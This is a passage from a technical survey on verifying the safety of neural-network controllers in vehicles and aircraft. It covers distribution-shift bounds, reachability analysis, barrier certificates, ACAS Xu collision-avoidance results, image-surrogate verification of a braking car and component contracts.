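Estimating a separate rate for each state doesn't keep the guarantee valid when the same state looks different. In Watson and colleagues' dark images, TaxiNet reported a centred, straight aircraft as pointing left so often that no interval from the bright images would contain the rate. More bright images would make this worse, because the intervals reflect only the number of images and narrow as it grows. Engineers who expect the light to change have to widen the intervals by an amount they justify separately. The states also have to be divided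 finely enough. If the new controller keeps the aircraft at the outer edge of a range of positions that the aircraft used to cross in the middle, the old rate for that range may no longer apply.

### Where the radius comes from

One objection to these methods is that they depend on the size of the shift, which can't be measured for conditions nobody has met. Rahaman and colleagues agree that it is unknowable without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions for which they have data. That seems reasonable for a shift between two known traffic densities, but much less so for the first snowfall. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the radius is known and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it isn't. But if engineers tune the radius until the test runs succeed, it fits those runs and gives no independent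 reason to trust the system in other conditions.

A stated radius is a claim that data can refute. For the bound from 199 calibration drives with a total variation radius of 0.03, an unlucky calibration set might give a true coverage of 92.2%, which the shift may lower to 89.2%. The bound should then fail on at most about 54 of 500 new drives. If it fails on 75, either the radius is too small or the calibration set was among the unluckiest 5%, and in both cases the engineers should calibrate again. They could not check the phrase "conditions similar to the test data" in this way. The check requires drives with extra sensors that measure the true state, although a runtime monitor can look for signs of a shift without them.

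Engineers can also divide the radius among the expected causes, because the total variation distance for the combined shift is at most the sum of the distances for each cause. A contract could allow 0.01 for unfamiliar weather, 0.01 for new road layouts and 0.01 for updates to the controller. The team that maintains the controller then has its own limit, and an update that exceeds it requires a new calibration. The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues similarly uses a "distribution shift budget" to limit how much the model error may grow from one controller to the next.

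This reply is convincing for changes that the engineers introduce themselves and for those that develop slowly enough to measure, but it is much weaker for sudden ones. When a car first drives in snow, there is no data to test the 0.01 figure for unfamiliar weather, and collecting 500 snowy drives requires driving in snow before the figure has been tested.

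## Verifying a neural controller together with the system it controls

When a controller reads the true state directly, engineers don't need error bounds or error rates to account for a perception module's wrong estimates, and they can sometimes prove that a model of the whole closed loop is safe. The controller is then typically a small network whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as position and speed.

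### Reaching a goal and avoiding danger

The usual requirement for such a loop is a reach-avoid specification. Every trajectory from a stated set of starting states must enter a goal set within a fixed number of steps, and no trajectory may enter an unsafe set. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe one step of the loop as

next state = x + (F(x) + u(x) + e) · δ

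Here x is the state, F(x) is how the state changes without control, u(x) is the network's command, e is a disturbance from a stated range, and δ is the length of the step. For starting states I, goal G, unsafe set A and T steps, the two halves of the specification are:

Reach: for every x in I, there is a step t ≤ T at which all states reachable from x lie in G

Avoid: at every step t ≤ T, no state reachable from I lies in A

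One standard test problem is a simplified car with four state variables, two for position and one each for heading and speed. If distances are in metres, the car starts in a square 5 cm wide, about 10.5 m from the target, and must reach the target area within 10 seconds.

The specification places no requirement on the car after those 10 seconds, and it does not require the car to stay in the goal after entering it. It also checks the state only at the end of each step. At 15 m/s and 0.2 s per step, a car could pass through a barrier one metre thick between two checks. Some tools avoid this gap by also enclosing the motion between checks.

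### Pushing a set of states forward

A simulation follows one starting state at a time. Forward reachability analysis follows all of them together:

1. Take a box that contains every starting state.
2. Use a network verifier to find the lowest and highest command the controller can give anywhere in the box.
3. Apply the vehicle model to these ranges of states and commands, including every permitted disturbance, and enclose the results in a new box.
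4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe set and whether it lies entirely within the goal.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new box until step T.

Each box contains every state the system can reach, and possibly others. If no box overlaps the unsafe set, the modelled system avoids it. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the system never reaches.

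The boxes often grow far beyond the true reachable set. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = x, and the next state is x − u. The true next state is always 0. But an analysis that tracks only the separate ranges of x and u loses the fact that u depends on x. It includes impossible cases such as x = 1 with u = −1, so it computes a range of −2 to 2 for the next state. After ten steps the range is −1,024 to 1,024.

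The shape of the set causes a similar loss, called wrapping error. If the system turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it has twice its area. If the system then turns that box by another 45 degrees, the next enclosing box doubles the area again, although the true set has not grown.

### Splitting, unrolling and working backwards

Splitting the range reduces both losses. If the engineer cuts the range from −1 to 1 into 100 equal pieces and analyses each separately, x and u can differ by at most 0.02 within a piece, so the next state lies between −0.02 and 0.02. But with four state variables, cutting each range into 100 pieces produces 100 million boxes to analyse.

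Symbolic analysis tracks how u depends on x. For a real network, a verifier might establish that u always lies between x − 0.1 and x + 0.1. The next state, x − u, then lies between −0.1 and 0.1, whereas treating x and u as separate intervals would give −2.1 to 2.1. Symbolic unrolling extends this over several steps by expressing later states in terms of the starting state. The problem then contains a copy of the network for every step, so the computation required grows quickly. For the 50-step car problem, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues unrolled at most ten steps at a time.

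Backward reachability analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes which states can lead into it. If none of them is a starting state, the system is safe. The analysis has to treat disturbances differently for the two halves of the specification. Take the lane-keeping car that removes half of its offset at each step, with perfect perception and a gust that moves it by up to 0.1 m:

x′ = x / 2 + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1

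If the goal is the strip within 0.5 m of the centre, the car is certain to be there after one step only if it starts at an offset of up to 0.8 m, although a favourable gust can bring it there from 1.2 m. A proof that the car reaches the strip can therefore cover only offsets up to 0.8 m. If the strip were instead an obstacle to avoid, every offset up to 1.2 m would count as dangerous.

Working backwards is difficult because many states can produce the same command, so the network cannot simply be run in reverse. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues start with the whole operating range, compute a box around the states that may lead to the target, and repeat the calculation within that box. For a spacecraft-like body with six state variables, this made the box about 200 times smaller. For the reach half, they propose a set of states and use forward analysis to confirm that every state in it reaches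 the goal.

Backward analysis can be worth the extra work. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a simulated ground robot for which it proved collision avoidance where forward analysis failed. Akinwande and colleagues combine the two in a method called FaBRIC, which works forward from the starting states for most of the steps and backward from the goal or unsafe set for the last few. For the car with a 1,000-neuron controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FaBRIC took 793 seconds in total. But for the six-variable body over ten steps, FaBRIC took about 14,800 seconds and forward analysis 7,200, so FaBRIC is not always faster.

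### Certificates

A certificate avoids following the system through time. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state and must satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0 for every permitted disturbance.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. Since each condition covers at most one time step, the verifier needs only one copy of the controller, and the guarantee has no time limit.

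For the car in the gusts, B(x) = |x| − 1 proves that the car never leaves its lane, because from any offset up to 1 m, one step takes it to an offset of at most 0.6 m. A Lyapunov function, again the distance from the centre, can prove the reach half by showing that a car starting at 1 m comes within 0.3 m of the centre in at most 14 steps. Forward analysis gives a tighter bound of three steps, because it uses the actual progress at each step, while the Lyapunov bound uses the smallest progress, 5 cm, for every step.

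Finding a suitable B is the hard part. If the car also has a sideways speed, |x| − 1 no longer works, because a car at 0.99 m that is drifting outwards will cross the edge. B has to combine position and speed. For a system with many variables, engineers may be unable to guess the right combination, so they can train a second network to serve as B. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space, and any counterexample it finds is added to the training data. Akinwande and colleagues note that certificates are often hard to compute in practice, and *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* also lists barrier construction among the main difficulties.

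The Hamilton-Jacobi method in that paper needs no guess. For each starting state, it computes the smallest safety margin the system will have up to time T under the worst disturbance. The system is safe from that state if the margin is positive. The margin is usually computed on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 100 million points for four variables and 10²⁴ for twelve.

| Method | What success shows | What failure shows | Main obstacle |
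|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No violation in the runs tried | A violation in the model | Rare violations escape it |
| Forward reachability | Safe from all starting states up to step T | Nothing definite | Bounds grow at every step |
| Backward reachability | Safe from all starting states up to step T | Where to look for a violation | Networks are hard to reverse |
| Certificate | Safe without a time limit | Nothing definite | Finding the function |
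| Hamilton-Jacobi | Safe from each state with a positive margin up to time T | A worst-case disturbance to test, if the calculation is exact | Grid size |

Because forward reachability and certificates say nothing definite when they fail, engineers usually search for violations by simulation first.

### ACAS Xu: a table, ten properties and a loop

The best-known test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers used a probabilistic model of encounters to compute a table of scores for five advisories: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the best score. The table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft computers.

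The developers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each could replace it and take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds.

The table gave the right scores for every situation it listed, so the networks had a nearly complete specification, which is rare for learned components. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. But the table did not specify what the networks should output between its entries, and matching the table would not show that the table itself kept aircraft apart.

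*Reluplex* introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten properties of the trained networks. The properties ruled out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advisories within a region, and strong turns when the aircraft would not reach the same height for a long time. One required the score for "no turn" to stay below a fixed limit (lower scores are better) if the intruder was distant and much slower. On a separate set of eight simpler properties, Reluplex settled all eight in at most 93 seconds each, while none of five existing solvers settled more than three within a limit of four hours per property.

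Each of these properties specifies a single advisory. One, for example, requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still advise the turn too late, or reverse it a second later. Verifying that the aircraft stay apart requires including their motion in the analysis.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the neural controller together with the aircraft it controls, under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A state is unsafe if it is a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet (152 m) apart horizontally. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 18.5 km apart, where the system is not yet active.

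They made the problem finite by rounding the state before it enters the network, so that they could run the network on each rounded value instead of reasoning about its neurons. They then worked backwards from the near-collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 cells. For each cell, they computed exactly where the aircraft had been one second earlier and kept only the earlier states in which the network would have given the command in question. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 18.5 km apart. Reaching that distance means a complete path leads from a normal start to a near-collision.

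The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, a slow aircraft turns as soon as the intruder comes within range, but by then it is too late. In another, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. A third encounter goes wrong after 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction is the same but the input is very different, and the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

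Random testing would probably have missed most of this. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same height. When the height difference was also changing, the average fell to 0.07, or about one near-collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations of that second type, the aircraft with the system never flew faster than 105 m/s in a near-collision, but the backward search found a near-collision in which it flew at 294 m/s.

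They also proved that in the rounded system, an aircraft flying within a restricted range of speeds, 305 to 366 m/s, never comes too close to an intruder. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It does not apply to the original networks, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the product.

The favourable assumptions make the negative result stronger, since neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot can explain the near-collisions. But the networks were an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did not analyse the table, so some of the bad turns could come from it. They also did not estimate how often such encounters occur in real traffic. A requirement that no encounter lead to a near-collision is much stricter than the developers' main measure, which compared the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do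 well on that measure even if it causes a few near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 test problems with neural controllers. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove the specification.

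| System | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
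| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | no result | not proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | smaller start only | not proved | no result |

The number of state variables does not determine how hard a system is to verify. CORA handled the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, in about half a minute, while CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting variable to a hundredth. For the pole on a cart, which takes 500 control steps, CORA needed the starting set reduced to about 2.6% of its original volume.

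Training can make a neural controller much easier to verify. CORA's verification time fell from almost seven minutes for the first robot controller to about two seconds for the second, which the developers trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. Engineers who know they will have to prove a property should probably consider verification when they choose a training method.

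The docking problem has only four variables, but nobody has solved it. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of this limit, but the starting states seem to matter at least as much. In the worst one, the spacecraft is 99 m away and moving at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. A bound on its speed that is 2% too loose therefore makes the proof fail immediately. When the JuliaReach team halved the starting speeds, their tool proved the property in about seven seconds.

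*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a newer method, CLIPPER. It puts linear bounds on both the network and the vehicle model to track how they depend on each other, and it can split the set of states at any step of the run. On discrete-time versions of the 2025 competition problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold, but it did not prove the quadrotor or docking problems. Cruise control, with six variables and 50 steps, took 0.5 seconds, compared with 12 and 111 seconds for two earlier tools of a similar type. The car took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 and 16,348. CORA took only 13 seconds on the car, probably because CLIPPER encloses the states in axis-aligned boxes, which introduce wrapping error when the car turns.

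None of the tools in that comparison proved the quadrotor property, although CORA proves it in the competition. The results differ because the competition models motion as continuous, whereas Akinwande and colleagues approximate it in discrete steps. The choice of model can even change whether a property holds, as it does for a pendulum that has to be within a certain range of angles after half a second. Three tools in the competition prove this property for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the command as changing continuously and finds a violation, and the property also fails in the discrete version. A specification for a control loop therefore has to state how often the controller acts and how the system it controls moves between those actions.

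The meaning of "unsafe" needs the same care. One competition problem uses a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 40 m above an intruder and is descending, with 25 seconds left before the two are close horizontally. It must stay at least 30 m above or below the intruder for the first ten seconds. Assuming the pilot always responds in the worst permitted way, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that the aircraft keeps this separation for the slowest of four descent rates and find violations for the other three. These violations are not near-collisions, because at least 15 seconds remain before the aircraft are close horizontally.

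The competition's controllers are all small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Tools that verify a network on its own can handle some with millions of parameters, but in a closed loop the tool has to bound the network again at every control step, starting from a set that already includes the errors from earlier steps. Sasaki and colleagues report that the list of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become two to three times faster on several of them.

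## Verifying a control loop that runs through a camera

The controllers in the verification competition take at most 12 numbers as input. An image-based controller takes hundreds or thousands of brightness values, and no equation gives those values as a function of the vehicle's position. Reachability analysis needs such an equation because it has to bound the controller's input before it can bound the command.

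An engineer can avoid images altogether by using a table of error rates, as in the TaxiNet analysis. The alternative is to replace the camera with a sensor surrogate, a model that generates an image from the state and a few other variables. Let P(x, e) be the image the camera takes in state x under conditions e, and let g(x, z) be the surrogate's image for the extra variables z, called latent variables. With a controller C and a vehicle model f, the real loop and the one the verifier analyses are:

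Real loop: next state = f(x, C(P(x, e)))

Surrogate loop: next state = f(x, C(g(x, z)))

Since g and C are both neural networks, they can be joined into one network whose only inputs are x and z. Tools for controllers that read the state directly can then analyse the combined network.

### Generated runway images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a taxiing aircraft. Their surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the training images. They used 10,000 training pictures from a flight simulator, taken from one 200-metre stretch of runway and each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

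The state is again the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Two latent variables are meant to cover the remaining differences between pictures, mainly how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines how much of a centre-line dash is visible. But their effects are learned during training, so a value of 0.3 does not correspond to any particular position.

Katz and colleagues proved that, for all images the generator can produce, the aircraft settles near the centre line within 16 seconds if it starts on the runway and heads within 10 degrees of the line's direction. They had trained the generator with latent values from −1 to 1, but their first verification results revealed flawed images near the ends of that range, so they narrowed it to −0.8 to 0.8.

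The surrogate acts as a contract's assumption that the camera delivers only images the generator can produce. As with any contract, a narrower assumption makes the proof easier. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained drew only the stretches between dashes, a common fault called mode collapse. A proof based on that generator would not have covered the controller's behavior on images containing a dash. Katz and colleagues detect such faults by measuring how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. This check finds gaps relative to the training images, but it can't show how the generator's images differ from those of a wet runway or another airport.

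### A braking car with two state variables

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tightened the analysis by adding the vehicle model to the joined network and unrolling several steps at once. For the taxiing aircraft, this reduced the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240. They also introduced a harder benchmark, emergency braking, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle and a network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image. The controller uses this estimate and the car's true speed to set the braking command 20 times a second. Starting distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

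This generator has four latent variables, which again have no physical meaning. In training, each came from a standard normal distribution, so most values lay between −2 and 2. The verifier checks only values from −0.01 to 0.01. All four variables in a random draw fall in that range about four times in a billion, so the proofs cover little more than one image for each distance.

With grayscale images, Cai and colleagues found crashes in 3,463 cells, proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided. Analysing one step at a time proved no cells safe, not even those where the car was almost 60 m away and barely moving. At that speed the car moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but the method rounds its position out to whole cells 60 cm wide, so in the analysis the car can advance a whole cell at each step until it hits the obstacle.

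Sending five commands a second instead of 20 made the proofs easier and left only 3.5% of cells undecided, but the number of cells with crashes rose by 4.4%. A higher share of proved cells therefore does not necessarily mean a better controller.

### What the surrogate can vary

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, removed the latent variables from a world model, a network that learns to generate what can be observed in an environment. Their model produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that latent variables have no correct range because they have no physical meaning, and that a wide range makes the reachable sets grow very large.

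The model followed the original system more closely than a GAN did in all three of the simple simulated tasks used to test it: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley and swinging a pendulum. However, the drawing program for these tasks always produces the same picture for the same state, so latent variables had no variation to represent. Outdoors, an obstacle 20 m away looks different at noon and at dusk, and a deterministic surrogate cannot represent both appearances.

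Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the latent variables but gave them physical meaning. Their colour model of the braking scene has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded the altitude with every training image, so the variable's values correspond to real sun positions. An engineer can compare this range with an operational design domain, but not the GAN's range of ±0.01.

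The range still covers only one condition, the sun's altitude. The training images come from a single town in the driving simulator CARLA, and the model has no variable for rain, fog or the appearance of the obstacle. The network also limits how the sun's altitude can change the image. The state alone determines eight patterns, and the altitude can only strengthen, weaken or shift each pattern as a whole before the network combines them, then do the same to the colours. This suits changes in brightness and tint, but probably not a shadow that lengthens as the sun sinks.

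The verifier also lets the sun's altitude change freely between steps, so the sun can jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. A proof that holds despite such jumps also holds for steady sunlight, but a crash found in this model may depend on light that could never occur.

### Results on the braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues first simulate thousands of runs from each cell to look for crashes. If they find none in a cell, they apply forward analysis, splitting, symbolic unrolling and finally backward analysis. They count a cell as verified if the proof covers every start in it and every permitted latent value, and as falsified if any simulated run from it crashes.

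| Surrogate | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Unrolling up to three steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grayscale | Combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 so far |

The combined procedure solves the grayscale benchmark completely. It spent about 1,030 of its 1,043 GPU-hours on the cells that the earlier method had left undecided. The 374 hours are not directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues report that figure for a controller that issues ten commands a second.

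The complete result uses the older GAN and its tiny latent range, so it covers almost no variation in the scene. The colour result covers the sun's altitude but is unfinished. All but three of its 1,825 unresolved cells have not yet been analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. The original network uses attention, a design that relates every part of an image to every other part and that verifiers can bound only loosely. Combined with the original colour GAN, it produced a problem too large for the memory of an H100, a processor built for AI work. Akinwande and colleagues therefore verified a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of pixels, and tested the cost of attention separately:

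| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified in about 10 GPU-hours | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Verifying a cell took about five minutes with the convolutional network and almost an hour with the largest network, which was the most accurate and took by far the longest. Engineers may therefore have to choose between more accurate perception and a proof.

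### What the braking specification tests

The published equations show how much these counts depend on the controller. In the model, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking and 7.93 m/s² under full braking, so it needs at least 56.7 m to stop from 30 m/s. In 31.5% of the starting box, the obstacle is closer than the shortest stopping distance for the car's speed. The unsafe set contains every state with a distance of zero or less, so no controller can meet the specification from those starts. When the calculation uses the benchmark's time steps, about 3,320 of the 10,000 cells contain at least one such start.

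Other starts are safe whatever the controller does. A car that never brakes still stops in time from every start in about 3,775 cells, so those cells can be proved safe without analysing any images. Backward analysis verified 3,774 grayscale cells, which suggests that it verified only these cells.

| Type of cell | Number | Grayscale result | Colour result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some starts are lost even with full braking | about 3,320 | all falsified | all falsified |
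| Every start is safe even without braking | about 3,775 | all verified | all verified |
| The outcome depends on the controller | about 2,905 | 2,760 verified, 145 falsified | 900 verified, 180 falsified, 1,825 unresolved |

The colour figures assume that all unresolved cells belong to the last group, likely because the other two groups do not require image analysis.

The falsified count is therefore a poor measure of the controller. One failing start falsifies a whole cell, and in grayscale about 3,320 of the 3,464 falsified cells contain starts that no controller could save. Only about 145 expose late or weak braking. The count also does not measure severity, because touching the obstacle at walking pace counts the same as hitting it at 25 m/s.

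The share of resolved cells can also mislead. Over 80% of the cells in the colour benchmark are resolved, but about 63% of the cells where the controller's commands matter are still unresolved. In grayscale, the controller is verified in about 95% of such cells.

The specification also requires the car to stop within 11.9 seconds. Without braking, a car at 30 m/s stops in 30 / 2.53 = 11.86 seconds, so every controller meets this requirement. A controller that ignored the camera and always braked fully would be safe from every start in about 6,680 cells, more than the 6,536 verified for the real controller. As with the SMIRK system, the specification needs another requirement that limits needless braking. Its assumption should also exclude starts from which the car cannot stop safely.

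The vehicle model needs the same scrutiny. The modeled car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without braking, far faster than a real car does when coasting, so on a real road fewer starting states would be safe without braking.

### The gap between the surrogate and the camera

Two scores measure how closely a surrogate reproduces images held out of its training. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images.

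| Scene | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN used for verification | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

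The braking comparison favours the world models because they learned from the same collection of drives that supplied the test images, whereas the training data of the two braking GANs is unpublished. The colour world model also received the correct sun altitude for each image. The taxiing comparison favours the GAN, which had already seen the test images in training.

A proof about the surrogate would hold for the real car if the vehicle model were correct and the surrogate could generate every image the camera can take in each state. No surrogate here meets that condition. Even with the correct sun altitude, the best colour model has an RMSE of 0.118, or about 30 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Robustness proofs for image networks typically allow changes of one to eight steps, so they would not cover an error this large. The approach therefore relies on the controller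 responding to the generated image much as it would to the real one, which has to be measured.

The reference images come from a simulator, so a second gap separates the simulator from a physical camera. The resolution is also far below that of a real driving system. Even if the 32 columns of pixels covered only 30 degrees of view, a car 1.8 m wide would be less than two pixels across at 60 m. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. They also do not guarantee that the bounds remain sound under rounding errors in the program that computes them.

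Estornell and colleagues similarly object that learned generators in general may not produce a set that contains all the true images. Their own method relies on the geometry of the scene.

### Measuring the gap with real runs

Geng and colleagues propose a statistical link between the surrogate and the original system:

1. Run the original system from randomly chosen starts.
2. Run the surrogate system from the same starts.
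3. Record the largest difference between the two trajectories in each pair.
4. Compute a conformal bound from these differences.
5. Widen the surrogate's final reachable set by that bound, and check whether the wider set still lies within the goal.

For the pole on a cart, the 95% bound was 0.093, compared with 1.472 for the GAN. Even so, widening the reachable set cut the share of successful cells that the method could prove from 85% to 13%. The method adds the same 0.093 to every state variable. For the pole's angle, that is 0.093 radians, or 5.3 degrees, and the goal allows only 12 degrees. The share fell less for the pendulum, from 93% to 65%, and for the car in the valley, from 96% to 94%.

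The "real" camera in these tests was the drawing program built into the tasks, so the bounds do not measure the gap to a physical camera. A revised version of the paper adds a braking-car example but leaves the statistical link to the real system for future work.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average, in this case over all starts. The pole task has 3,600 cells, so the bound could fail from every start in 180 of them and still hold 95% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the system is safe with 95% probability from any particular proved cell.

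A more basic objection is that the statistical link brings back the sampling problem the surrogate was meant to avoid. Conformal bounds hold only for exchangeable cases, and runs in a simulator or on a sunny test track are not exchangeable with winter traffic.

If the engineers have representative runs of the real car, they can count how many were safe, without using a surrogate or a verifier. As with the runway images, 299 independent runs without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 1%. If the runs are not representative, neither the direct count nor the conformal bound is valid.

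This objection seems right about the overall probability of failure, but a surrogate can still be useful. The measured bound on the trajectories still holds if engineers change the goal or the safety limit, provided the controller and the conditions stay the same. The analysis also shows which starting states are close to failure, which a count of safe runs does not. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in world models also occurred in real systems. Engineers can test each predicted failure in the full simulator or on a track with a soft dummy obstacle. For the braking car, they could begin with the roughly 145 grayscale cells in which full braking would have prevented the crash.

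## Combining contracts across components and over time

Analysing a whole camera loop at once took hundreds of GPU-hours, even for a car with only two state variables. For larger systems, engineers can write a contract for each component, check the components separately, and derive a contract for the system from the results.

### Turning two contracts into one

In the braking car example, a detector reports the distance to the obstacle, and the controller, a planner, decides when to brake. Suppose rain makes the detector less accurate.

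| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight without fog, rain of r mm per hour | The estimate is at most 2.5 + 0.5 · r metres too long |
| Planner | The estimate is at most 5.5 m too long, the speed is 15 m/s, the brakes deliver 6 m/s² | The car stops before the obstacle |

The detector's guarantee ensures that the planner's assumption about the estimate holds if 2.5 + 0.5 · r ≤ 5.5, which is true for rain of up to 6 mm per hour. The system's contract is therefore that a car travelling at 15 m/s, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², stops before the obstacle in daylight without fog and in at most 6 mm of rain per hour.

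The 6 mm limit appears in neither component's contract. It is the part of the planner's assumption that the detector's guarantee does not cover, so it becomes an assumption about the environment. The combined contract omits the estimate, which is internal to the system.

Goyal and colleagues used two general conditions to check that the contracts of a simulated car's components add up to the contract of the whole:

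1. If every component satisfies its contract, the system satisfies its own.
2. For each component, the system's assumption and the contracts of the other components together imply that component's assumption.

Engineers also need to know when they can replace a component. A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose a new detector's distance estimates are at most 2 m too long under the same conditions as before, except that it works in any rain. Its contract refines the old one, so the system's contract still holds and engineers don't need to repeat the analysis. The contract of a more accurate detector that needs street lighting does not refine the old one, because it adds an assumption.

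Several programs automate such calculations. According to *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, OCRA and AGREE verify that component contracts imply the system's contract, and CHASE checks requirements for contradictions. *Pacti* introduced a tool that computes the combined contract. The tool can also compute a quotient, the loosest contract for a missing component that still lets the system meet its target. The 2026 paper extends the tool to a class of contracts that refer to time, where the hard part is eliminating internal variables such as the estimate. In its braking example, a vehicle follows speed commands to within 0.5 m/s and must travel at most d − 1 m in the next second, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The missing component is the supervisor that issues the commands. The vehicle meets its target if the supervisor never commands more than d − 1.5 m/s,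 so the limit is 2.5 m/s when the obstacle is 4 m away.

*Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) expresses robustness properties as contracts for both perception networks and neural controllers. A solver's proof about one network can then be used in an argument about the whole system, although the contracts still rely on robustness as an imperfect substitute for correctness.

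### Two true contracts and a collision

We can compare 2.5 m with 5.5 m only if both numbers measure the same thing. Suppose the detector takes 0.3 s to process an image. Its guarantee refers to the distance when the camera took the image, but the planner's assumption refers to the distance when the estimate arrives. The car travels 4.5 m in between, so on a dry road an estimate that was 2.5 m too long when the image was taken is 7 m too long when it arrives. In the worst case, the car starts braking 17.25 m from the obstacle, needs 18.75 m to stop, and hits it at about 4.2 m/s.

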